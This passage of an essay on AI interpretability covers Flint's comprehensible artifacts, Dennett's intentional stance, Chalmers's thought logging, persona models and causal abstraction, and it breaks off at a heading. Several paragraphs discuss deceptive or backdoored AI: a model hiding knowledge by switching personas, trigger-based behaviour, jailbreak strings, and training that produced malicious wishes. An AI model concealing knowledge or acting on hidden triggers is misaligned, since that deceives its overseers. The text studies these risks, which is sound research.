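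The story about rows and tables has a similar gap, because it correctly describes a query's answer but leaves out how long the query takes. Adding the redundant condition a=c to a query for records where a=b and b=c doesn't change the answer, but it makes the query much faster on some database servers. Other pairs of equivalent queries differ in speed by a factor of thousands. If the faster query takes a twentieth of a second, one that is 5,000 times slower takes more than four minutes. Whether the story is accurate therefore depends on whether speed matters to the person using the database.

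Joel on Software says that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky", so programmers eventually have to learn what their abstractions hide. If so, hardly any story about a complex artifact is accurate for every purpose. *Explanation for Whom?* describes a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same chart of what influenced a model's output and disagree about whether it explains anything, perhaps because they had different questions. A story that answers one question may be useless for the other.

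Flint's third definition is recursive. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by only a limited amount of "glue". A car qualifies because its engine has a helpful story, and so do the engine's parts. Suppose an artifact has five parts, each of those has five parts, and each of those has five more. That makes 156 stories to check, including the one about the whole, but nobody has to consider more than six at a time, one for an artifact and five for its parts.

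According to Flint, a neural network that tells cats from dogs has a helpful story but isn't comprehensible. The story is that a program passes in a picture and gets back a label with a probability. A developer can use the network on that basis, though nobody knows how to divide it into parts with stories of their own. Even the outer story may be less helpful than Flint suggests, because a developer can't use it to predict what the network will do with a picture of a fox, or which dogs it tends to mistake for cats. Users can discover some of these limits by testing, but predicting where a story will fail often requires knowledge of the level below, as it does with slow database queries.

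### Design and search

Flint described design as a loop of construction and factorization. In construction, an engineer joins materials until something works. In factorization, she rearranges the result into parts that can each be explained by a short story, so that she can forget the details. Too much construction produces something like a house where electricians keep adding cables without removing any. Factorizing too early produces neat parts for a problem nobody understands yet.

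To see whether his own work fitted this description, Flint took notes every ten minutes while he spent about five hours writing a small script to set up projects on Google's cloud service. He mostly did construction. At one point he had a loop that repeatedly checked with Google's servers whether a project was ready, and stopped after a time limit. He moved the loop into its own function, and after that he only had to remember that the function returned either success or an error.

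He also learned through construction that one of his stories was wrong. A request came back with error 403, which by convention means that the caller lacks permission, so he tried different ways of logging in. He later found that the service also returned 403 when a project didn't exist. He had applied a story about web services in general to this one without checking it. One programmer made these observations while watching himself do a fairly routine job, so they illustrate his account but don't test it.

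Flint uses "search" to mean choosing a measure of success, trying many artifacts and keeping what scores best. Training a neural network is a search because it repeatedly measures the network's error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Flint called this construction without factorization. Most possible programs are tangled, so a process that doesn't account for comprehensibility will almost certainly produce a tangled one.

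Some readers of the essay objected that natural selection is also a search, yet animals have parts that people can partly understand, such as bones for support and a tube that food passes through. Flint agreed that evolved organisms have parts, but pointed out that biologists have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand how they work. He thought that understanding something requires stories as well as parts. Another reader made a similar point about designed things, saying that Isaac Newton wouldn't have learned much from a pile of smartphones without their documentation.

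Engineers can also make search favour comprehensible results, an exception that Flint allowed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights (the parameters that multiply signals) forced to zero. The circuits that carried out particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same error. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports an automatic search for descriptions of single weights. Among nonzero weights with a large effect on prediction error, the search found understandable descriptions for up to 20–30% in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones. But sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and according to the 2025 paper they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Someone also still has to work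 out a story for each circuit, even a small one.

### Does trust require a story?

Flint imagined having to sort lists of integers in a setting where one mistake would kill many beings. He wouldn't use a neural network trained to sort, even if it had passed every test, because the tests would have included only lists up to some length and integers up to some size. He would want to take the network apart and write down what each piece did in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Daniel Filan also uses pseudocode in his account of mechanistic transparency.

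A hand-written program might instead find the smallest item and put it first, then find the smallest of the rest and put it second, and so on. After k rounds, the first k places hold the k smallest items in order. This is true for lists of any length, including those nobody has tested.

His argument about trust can be set out as follows:

1. Testing alone can't show that a sophisticated artifact will behave acceptably in every situation that matters.
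2. People should therefore trust such an artifact only if they understand how it works.
3. They can understand something so complex only through parts that have simple and accurate stories.
4. Search doesn't produce such parts.
5. So people have no good way to trust the sophisticated artifacts that search produces.

The first premise is true if "acceptably" means without a single error, because, as Dijkstra argued, tests can cover only a negligible share of the possible inputs. But few systems need to be perfect. One reader replied that the network would be a better choice than a person sorting by hand, if the lists in use resembled the tested ones. The same reader thought it better still to avoid building a system in which one sorting error is catastrophic. Flint conceded that his example was unrealistic, but argued that some conditions must always hold. For instance, an advanced AI system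 should never push the Earth's temperature outside the range that people can survive. An error rate measured on typical inputs is enough reason to trust a call-blocking app, but not an AI system that must meet such a condition.

The second premise is too strong, because people can have good reasons to trust something they don't understand. Physicians vaccinated against smallpox before anyone had a clear concept of a virus. They could see that it worked, and later patients were much like earlier ones. A computer can also check a proof that a program sorts correctly without any person following each step, though somebody must understand what the proof establishes. Understanding becomes more important when an artifact will be used in situations unlike those in its tests. Aircraft regulators require both test results and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

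The third premise is plausible because people have limited memory. But a reader can have a good story about every part of a program and still miss how the parts interact, as Littman's less systematic programmers did. Flint's limit on glue is meant to prevent this, but it works only if real systems stay within the limit.

Sparse models are a partial exception to the fourth premise. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further and argues that, of the many models that are usually almost equally accurate on a finite dataset, one is likely to be simple enough to read, such as a short list of if–then rules. Flint welcomed her work but thought it covered only artifacts that people can understand by looking at them, like a hammer. He also wanted to include artifacts like 3D printers, which are hard to understand that way but easy with a good manual.

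The conclusion is therefore most convincing for a system that must work in unfamiliar conditions and in which even rare failures would be intolerable. For many other trained programs, careful testing is enough.

### Does a program work because of its story?

One reader suggested separating design from search by asking why an artifact works. The hand-written sorting program works because its author arranged the steps to make the sentence about k rounds true, while the neural network works because training kept whatever scored well. Most practical software falls in between, since programmers also try things and fix what fails. The reader added that a story written afterwards is not the reason an artifact works, and neither would be a story that a search found together with the artifact.

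Flint answered that he hadn't meant the story to play any causal role. A manual doesn't make an air conditioner run, and the manufacturer may write the manual last. He cared only whether the manual accurately described how the machine works. But he agreed that searching for pairs of artifacts and stories wouldn't help, because nothing in the search would distinguish a faithful story from a false one.

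Flint is right about manuals, but the reader's question still matters because it affects how much evidence there is for a story. If an engineer relies on a badly wrong story at every step, the artifact will probably fail, as Flint's script did when he misread error 403. A working artifact is therefore some evidence for the story its engineer relied on, but not for one written later, because the artifact would have worked just as well without it. Even when the engineer did rely on the story, the evidence isn't conclusive. Researchers were able to steer robotic limbs for decades using false assumptions about neurons, because the brain compensated for the errors.

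### Stories made up afterwards

An explanation written after the fact can still be accurate. Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, argued that nobody designs software in the orderly way that textbooks suggest, because requirements change, people make mistakes, and details emerge that force them to backtrack. They advised programmers to "fake" a rational process by writing the documents that an ideal one would have produced, and revising them after each change as if it had been part of the original design. These documents misrepresent how the program was developed, but they can accurately describe how it works, and a maintainer can check that description against the code.

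Stories about learned models are harder to check. Flint discussed work by Mike Wu and colleagues, who trained neural networks to make medical predictions that a decision tree (a series of yes/no questions) could closely imitate. On one task, the tree agreed with the network in about 85–90% of test cases. The training did nothing to make the network work like a tree internally, and the tree can't explain the remaining 10–15% of cases, where the network gave the opposite answer.

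A method may even produce plausible descriptions when there is nothing to describe. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) took language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and applied a popular method for finding patterns in a network's activity. The patterns still looked meaningful by the usual automatic scores. The method may find more in trained models, as the paper acknowledges, but a good average score is not evidence that it has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many failures of this kind and adds that people who have seen a behaviour can devise many plausible stories for it.

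Several incompatible stories may also fit the same program equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks that compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. The paper tested just two candidate algorithms on a network and found perfect implementations of both, so an engineer who had tried only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

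*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a proper check of an explanation must be able to refute it. It discusses a method in which one component describes a model's inner activity in words and another reconstructs the activity from the description. A description such as "The model is deciding to soften bad news" might be plausible but unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match what the model is doing. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that explanations should predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change that. Such predictions could prove an explanation wrong, so people have a reason to believe it if the predictions hold.

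### Satisfying stories

"Softening bad news" is also appealing because a considerate person might do it. *Narrative Explanation* (Velleman, 2003) examines why ordinary stories seem to explain events. A common answer is that they give causes. "The king died and then the queen died of grief" connects the two deaths, whereas "the king died and then the queen died" only lists them.

Velleman disagreed, using an example of Aristotle's in which a statue of a man called Mitys falls on his murderer and kills him. It is a good story even if the statue fell by accident. Velleman held that a story takes its audience through a familiar sequence of emotions and brings them to rest, in this case from indignation to satisfaction. The audience then knows how it feels about the events, and may believe it knows how they came about. In his words, "it mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". People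 reasonably prefer accounts that explain more, so mistaking a satisfying story for an explanation can also lead them to believe an unlikely account.

Programmers tell one another stories of this kind. Suppose the call-blocking app lets a nuisance call through on the evening after a manager overruled the programmers and released a new version early. The cause might be that the list of numbers was four days old, though it would be satisfying to blame the manager's haste. The team could check by giving the old version the same list and the same call. If the old version also let the call through, the early release wasn't the cause.

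In *Narrative Understanding*, Prescott-Couch (2024) replies to critics such as Velleman. He accepts that a story is a poor way to convey causes, which a writer can simply state. But he agrees with defenders of the ability view that understanding also requires skill in using an explanation, and thinks a story can develop this skill by rearranging what people know. A phone book sorted by number contains the same information as an ordinary one, but makes it much easier to find out who has a given number. One of his examples is *Evicted*, in which the sociologist Matthew Desmond follows particular tenants and landlords. A reader who has imagined how eviction disrupts a child's schooling may more easily work out what a new housing policy would change than someone who has studied only a causal model.

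Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, also denies that providing an explanatory model is enough for understanding. Prescott-Couch supports his view with examples, not experiments. It is compatible with Velleman's, because a story could both improve people's skill and make them overconfident. Whether a story improves skill probably depends on its content. Kieras's *Star Trek* story made no difference to people who already knew how the control panel's parts were connected.

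### One run and general behaviour

An account of the missed call describes one run of the app, so it can be entirely true without showing how the app generally behaves. When the remainder program divides 100 by 7, for example, it subtracts 56, 28 and 14 in the first three rounds and nothing in the fourth. When it divides 60 by 7, it subtracts 56 in the first round and nothing in the other three. An account of only the division of 100 could therefore lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the program always subtracts in every round but the last.

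The general story is that in each round the program halves dd and then subtracts dd from r if dd is no larger than r. This story uses variables instead of the numbers from one run and includes a condition, so it also applies to inputs that nobody has tried. An execution trace can completely confirm an account of one run. A single trace can refute the general story, but confirming it for all inputs requires an argument like Dijkstra's.

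A general story, such as the tale of the actors, can still describe events in order. That tale is general because it covers what the company does *if* an actor goes missing. But chronological order is often a poor way to arrange documentation. Parnas and Clements criticised "stream of execution" writing, which describes a system's actions in the order they happen, because later readers can't find the facts they need or notice which are missing. A maintainer who wants to know how the app treats withheld numbers would have to read the whole sequence. A newcomer might still find the sequence easier to learn from, so the two readers may need different documents.

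### When people lack the concepts

A true story may not be simple to an audience that lacks the concepts it uses. On Flint's measure, either changing the artifact or teaching the audience could solve this. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, recommends teaching. He holds that a good explanation of a neural network is faithful to the network, understandable to the person interpreting it, and effectively communicated. He thinks researchers have focused mainly on faithfulness. His proposal, concept enrichment, uses an AI's own representations to teach people new and useful concepts. It has two versions, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. As their names suggest, the first teaches the concepts before giving the explanation, and the second teaches through questions.

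Learning a concept takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the concept is useful often enough. If a concept takes an hour to learn and shortens each later explanation from ten minutes to four, ten explanations save as much time as the concept took to learn.

It is uncertain whether people can learn all the concepts that networks use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a principle of "Explanatory Optimism", which says that people could understand an AI's concepts given the right explanation, even if nobody understands them yet. The principle allows as much time and memory as necessary, so an explanation that took a lifetime to follow would be consistent with it but wouldn't be simple in Flint's sense.

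Experiments have shown that a machine can teach people easy concepts. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), 60 people learned ten concepts, each of which made two of five lines likely and the other three unlikely. Everyone saw two examples of each concept. Half the participants saw random examples and half saw examples chosen by a trained program, and the second group learned the concepts better. But the researchers had invented the concepts and could have explained any of them in a sentence. A network's own concepts may be a kind that learners wouldn't think to look for.

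Hewitt and colleagues, in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that existing vocabulary doesn't cover. They demonstrated the idea with one new word that controlled the length of a language model's answers and another that made them more varied. People already understand length and variety, so the demonstration shows that a new word can help people control a model, but not that it can teach them an unfamiliar concept.

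Kim and colleagues would test whether someone has learned a machine's concept by asking them to apply it to new examples, for instance by judging which answers a model would count as good. A person who passes knows how to use the concept, but a story that uses it might still be false. Existing words can also mislead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the component that describes a model's activity could come to use words as a private code that the reconstructing component could decode but people could not. Someone who read those words in their usual sense might find the story simple, but it would be false.

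## Describing a program by its beliefs and goals

A description of what a program "believes" and "wants" is easy to follow because nearly everyone can use those words. Chess players say that a program wants to control the centre of the board, or hasn't noticed a threat to its rook. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that describing a machine this way can be a legitimate method of predicting what it will do. He called the method the intentional stance. It treats a system as having beliefs and goals and assumes that the system acts sensibly on them.

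### Three ways to predict a chess move

Dennett compared the intentional stance with two others, using a chess-playing computer as his main example.

From the physical stance, a person predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer, this would mean working out what happens in every circuit. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) calls the attempt "pointless and herculean", because the machine has too many critical variables. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

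A person taking the design stance predicts a program's behaviour from how it is meant to work, assuming that it won't break down. Suppose a program looks three moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. Somebody who knew the scoring rules could work out its exact move on paper, but with 30 legal moves at each turn, they would have to score 27,000 positions.

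From the intentional stance, a person looks at the board and asks what a sensible player who wanted to win would do. If the program can safely capture a queen, it probably will. This takes seconds and works even for someone who has never seen the code, but it is much less precise. Dennett (1991) estimated in *Real Patterns* that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of 30.

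Dennett also applied all three stances to an imaginary chess computer built in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. The grid has no other physics, so predictions from the physical stance are never wrong. Some groups of cells, such as five-cell "gliders", travel across the grid, and in principle people could build the chess computer out of them. He quotes an estimate of ten trillion cells for a machine of this general kind. Following that many cells through 300,000 ticks, at a billion cells a second, would take about 95 years.

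Someone who knows about gliders can ignore most of the individual cells. Someone who recognises the computer's symbols can ignore the gliders, and someone who recognises a game of chess can predict the next move just by looking for a good one. The predictions get faster, but they also get riskier because the program may play badly and stray cells may break the machine. The stances overlap with Marr's levels, but Dennett was describing ways to predict a system, whereas Marr wanted to explain one.

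### The program that wants its queen out early

Dennett also told of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, although that aim was not written anywhere in the program. The description is still useful to an opponent, who can expect to chase the queen around the board.

Suppose a chess program scores one point for every square its pieces attack and searches only three moves ahead. A queen in the open attacks many squares, and the threats to it often arise beyond those three moves. The program would therefore bring its queen out in most games, even if its author had never thought about when queens should move. A maintainer who took "it wants to bring its queen out" as a guide to the code would look for a rule about queens and find none.

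Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that, for Dennett, anything people can predict by treating it as though it had beliefs or plans is an intentional system, whether or not it "really" has them. Good chess computers qualify. A description that keeps giving correct predictions can't be doing so by luck, and Dennett wanted to explain what people get right when they use one, rather than treat it as merely convenient.

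### When a pattern is real

Dennett answered that they had found a real pattern. To explain what makes a pattern real, he used six pictures of 900 dots each. A program made each picture by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to form black bars, and then changing some dots at random. One way to describe such a picture is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes/no question). Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the picture is shorter than this list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

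How much shorter the description can be depends on how many dots have the wrong colour. Picking out one dot from 900 takes ten bits, because ten yes/no answers can distinguish 1,024 things. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, the description "bars, except for these nine dots" needs 90 bits for the exceptions. If 10 per cent are wrong, listing the 90 exceptions one at a time takes 900 bits and saves nothing. It takes fewer bits to number every possible set of k exceptions and give the number of the right set. There are C(900, k) such sets, the number of ways to choose k dots from 900, so log₂ C(900, k) bits are enough.

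| Dots with the wrong colour | Number of exceptions | Bits to list them singly | Bits using the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 70 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 418 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 725 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 895 |

These figures leave out the few bits needed to describe the bars and give the number of exceptions. With those included, the last row comes to slightly more than 900 bits, so the bars are no longer a real pattern. They are still a real pattern at 25 per cent, although someone who only tried listing the exceptions one by one would have concluded that they were not.

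People often don't need an exact copy and can say "bars, with 10 per cent noise", accepting that one dot in ten will be wrong. They can accept similar errors when predicting the queen's moves. Suppose the program brings the queen out within eight moves in 90 games out of 100. Someone who bets on this every time will lose ten bets. A second observer notices that in six of those ten games, the opening had blocked the queen's path. By checking the opening first, she loses only four. Her pattern is more accurate but takes longer to use. On Dennett's view both patterns are real, and which one to use depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much work a person can put in.

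"It wants its queen out early" is therefore true of how the program plays, with a known error rate, but false as a claim that the code contains a rule about queens. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which aren't physical parts of an object but are needed for correct calculations. The description still does badly on two of the five tests of understanding. "It moved its queen because it wanted to" barely explains the move, and a person would have to know about the points for attacked squares to know what to change.

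### Objections and replies

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. By that standard, the chess program has no belief about queens. Dennett replied that many small causes can produce an orderly pattern even if none of them represents it. Birds' wings, for example, follow aerodynamic principles that are not represented anywhere in the bird. This reply is convincing for behaviour already observed. But Fodor could answer that we have less reason to expect a pattern to last when conditions change if no inner structure maintains it.

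A related worry is that beliefs, as Dennett describes them, never cause anything. He replied that people can test what a belief causes by changing one thing at a time. A restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by would come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to its readers affects the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters.

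Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something more accurate. Dennett agreed that a more detailed description would predict more, but doubted that it would be practical to use. Whether it is practical depends on the system. Nobody needs to attribute beliefs and goals to Dijkstra's remainder program to predict what it will do, because its design is short enough to follow.

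Dennett presents Richard Rorty as holding that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it. Dennett pointed to astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. People have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

Dennett's disagreement with Donald Davidson is more troubling for AI developers. Davidson thought that two good interpretations of the same person would differ only in how they expressed the same facts, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. Dennett thought they could be equally accurate in the long run and still disagree about a crucial case, such as whether a woman called Ella will kill herself. He also thought there need be no deeper fact about which one described her real beliefs. Similarly, two descriptions of an AI system might each predict its behaviour correctly 95% of the time but disagree about whether it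 would ever sabotage its developer. A closer look at the system might settle the prediction, but Dennett noted that anyone who looks that closely is no longer taking the intentional stance.

Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual case for real patterns. A model can compress past behaviour well without predicting future behaviour. For example, a short description of 100 recorded games may be useless for predicting the next 100 if the program meets a different kind of opponent.

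### Looking for beliefs and goals inside

Dennett's method relies on behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes using a system's internals as well, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or thinking it 50 per cent likely.

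Many researchers look for the concepts that are active in a network. Chalmers argues that this isn't enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against killing them. Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

He therefore proposes "thought logging", a system that would record another system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Ideally it would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

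Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence that an inner state represents something. The first is information, which means that the state tends to occur when the thing is present, as some neurons fire when an animal sees an edge. The second is use, which means that the state leads the system to act in ways that suit the thing. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if the system's beliefs were true. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly combine the two.

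Kenneth Li and colleagues, whom Chalmers cites, found both kinds of evidence in a network trained on the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's activity, to detect whether a given square held a black piece. When they altered the activity so that the probe would report a white piece, the network chose moves that better suited a board with a white piece there.

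This worked because the researchers knew where the pieces were. Chalmers points out that such knowledge is much harder to get outside small artificial worlds. Researchers must also usually choose each proposition in advance, so probes won't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. It isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals.

Other methods have different gaps. Researchers have edited a language model so that its answers placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But the edited model didn't complete a sentence about Rome having a tower with the Eiffel Tower, so the edit may not have changed anything as general as a belief. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features, can find features that nobody was looking for. One autoencoder with 34 million features had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but such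 features mostly correspond to concepts, not whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate and incomplete account of what happens inside the model.

Chalmers also sees two more basic obstacles. A complete log might be infinite, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or windy, and so on. Also, nobody has a complete theory of which physical or computational facts give a system a particular belief. He expects the work to take decades.

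Some critics will object that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs to record. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" instead. These let developers study a system's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief as interpretivists such as Dennett define belief. However, he only stipulates what the new word means and leaves open what belief is.

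### Knowing before the system runs

Daniel Filan wants developers to be able to tell, before they deploy an AI system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He rejects definitions of agency in Dennett's style because they don't help with this. Under one such definition, a system is an agent if people can't usefully predict it mechanically, but can predict it by assuming it comes close to achieving some objective. What counts as useful depends on the observer. People can find out whether the assumption predicts well only by watching the system run, when it may already be dangerous. Filan wants definitions based on facts that developers can easily establish about a system beforehand.

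More testing wouldn't fully answer the objection. Filan imagines a system that behaves differently once it receives the factors of a particular huge number. If nobody can work out those factors during training, no test can include them.

Dennett's test depends less on the observer than it seems to, which is the best reply to the first half of the objection. A shorter description of a system's behaviour either exists or doesn't, regardless of what anyone finds convenient, though people must still decide how many errors to accept.

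Filan suggested an answer to the second half of his objection. He treats a definition of temperature in terms of energy and entropy as dependent on an observer's beliefs, yet for almost every system it gives the same result as a thermometer. Similarly, if researchers worked out which internal structures justify expecting a system to pursue a goal, they could look for those structures before deploying it. Dennett's stance would specify the kind of behaviour they were trying to predict, and Chalmers's programme might provide a way to detect the structures. In practice, Filan's objection still stands because nobody yet has a reliable way to detect goals.

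### Language models as characters

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it written by or about people with beliefs and goals. Developers then train it to answer users as a helpful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the first stage teaches the model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that the second mainly refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people should attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant and be more careful about attributing them to the model, just as readers shouldn't assume that an author shares a character's beliefs.

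To predict what a model will learn from an example, the account says developers can ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. This fits a surprising result in which a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests began to express wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who plants security flaws unasked is more likely to be malicious. When the requests asked for insecure code, the same training didn't have this broad effect, because the model was then just following instructions. Both results came out before Marks and colleagues wrote, so they are weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be, although the general idea is older.

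Marks and colleagues at Anthropic also gave the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user. A coin toss would decide whether the user wanted the model to solve an easy dice problem (heads) or help poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before its assistant training, the same model typically gave both outcomes about equal chances across 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the user's message, which the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. A description of the Assistant correctly predicts which outcome the model favours, but doesn't explain why the Assistant's preferences affect the user's words.

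Other behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. Language models have output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-nonsense can make some of them comply with harmful requests. One model, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute most such cases to the model's limited ability to play its part, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C can't write a convincing chemist. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports the account and other behaviour can be attributed to limited ability. They do say that evidence of the Assistant's words serving some purpose other than portraying the Assistant would count against it.

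If we study each of a model's simulated characters separately, we could miss a deception. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to be Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Neither character lies, since Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole hides what it knows.

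Researchers disagree about whether the Assistant is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Jonathan Birch has argued that such characters are an illusion, because data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each handle part of one conversation, and no single thing lasts through the whole conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the conversation rather than in any one machine, and that people can't predict the conversation efficiently without attributing beliefs and goals to the character.

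Keeling and Street accept that being able to predict a character's behaviour from its goals isn't always enough to show that it has a mind. When two people play a ruthless queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons, you can predict much of what happens from the characters' goals. But the players' own minds explain it more simply and robustly, because that explanation needs only two minds instead of four, so the queen and the bard don't have minds of their own. Keeling and Street think a conversation with a language model has no such simpler description, but they present this as plausible, not proven.

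A character description is more useful if people can say in advance how widely a trait will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five language models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic, then measured how often they did so on others. For each pair of topics, the rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

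where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs about 31% of the time. At 84% for medical advice, the figure for home repairs would be 50%.

In each of the 14 main comparisons, a single line for all five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation. A line fitted without one of the models predicted that model less accurately, accounting for a median of 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. A developer could therefore estimate how a new model would behave on untested topics, but would first have to run it on the training topic. The method therefore only partly answers Filan.

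The results also show that a description of the character is not always enough to predict how far a behaviour will spread. Mukherjee and colleagues sometimes trained only three of a network's layers, the stages through which it processes its input. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference. But when they trained models to give unsafe medical advice, the slope β for home repairs was 0.63 if they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if they changed only the last three. The training examples suggested the same character in both cases, so someone who knew only the character would have expected the same spread.

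## When a high-level description is true of the program underneath

A description can predict what a program does without being true of how it works, as with the chess program that "wants its queen out early". This is so even when its predictions are perfect. Someone who mistook Dijkstra's remainder program for the one that subtracts d repeatedly would predict every answer correctly, but would look in the wrong place for a fault.

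Researchers who study neural networks use a stricter standard, causal abstraction. A high-level description meets it if changing one of the description's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the program. Flint calls a story accurate if people can rely on it without harm or surprise, whereas this standard also asks whether the story's parts correspond to anything inside. (Daniel Filan requires something similar, faithfulness, of the explanations that make a program transparent.)

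### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One program might add a and b first and then c, while another might add b and c first and then a. Both produce the same output for every input, so we can't distinguish them by testing inputs and outputs alone.

An intervention can tell the programs apart. We run each program on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 7). Then we run the base input again, but replace the intermediate sum with the one from the source run and let the program finish.

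| | Adds a and b first | Adds b and c first |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate sum, base input | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Intermediate sum, source input | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Output after the replacement | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

This is an interchange intervention, which sets part of a program to the value it would have had on another input, the source. Some sources don't distinguish the two accounts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (4, 5, 6), for which both programs would output 12. The accounts agree whenever a and c change by the same amount between the base and the source. With numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10, that happens 6.7% of the time, so three random pairs would all fail to distinguish the accounts only about three times in 10,000.

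A third program could copy a, b and c into three cells and add them all at once, without ever computing a + b. But if researchers treat the first two cells together as the place that holds a + b, and replace both, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which matches the first account. Replacing the last two cells gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, which matches the second. Both accounts pass because the output at that point depends on a and b only through their sum, and on b and c only through theirs. To show that a program has already added a and b, researchers must also show that they can no longer change a on its own. In the third program they still can, since replacing only the first cell gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

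A network can work differently from its designers' account without the difference showing in its ordinary behaviour. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audited 50 small networks, with 64 candidate accounts of how they worked. Watching the networks run could not reveal which account was true. In audited networks, the intended account mispredicted 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

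### The definition

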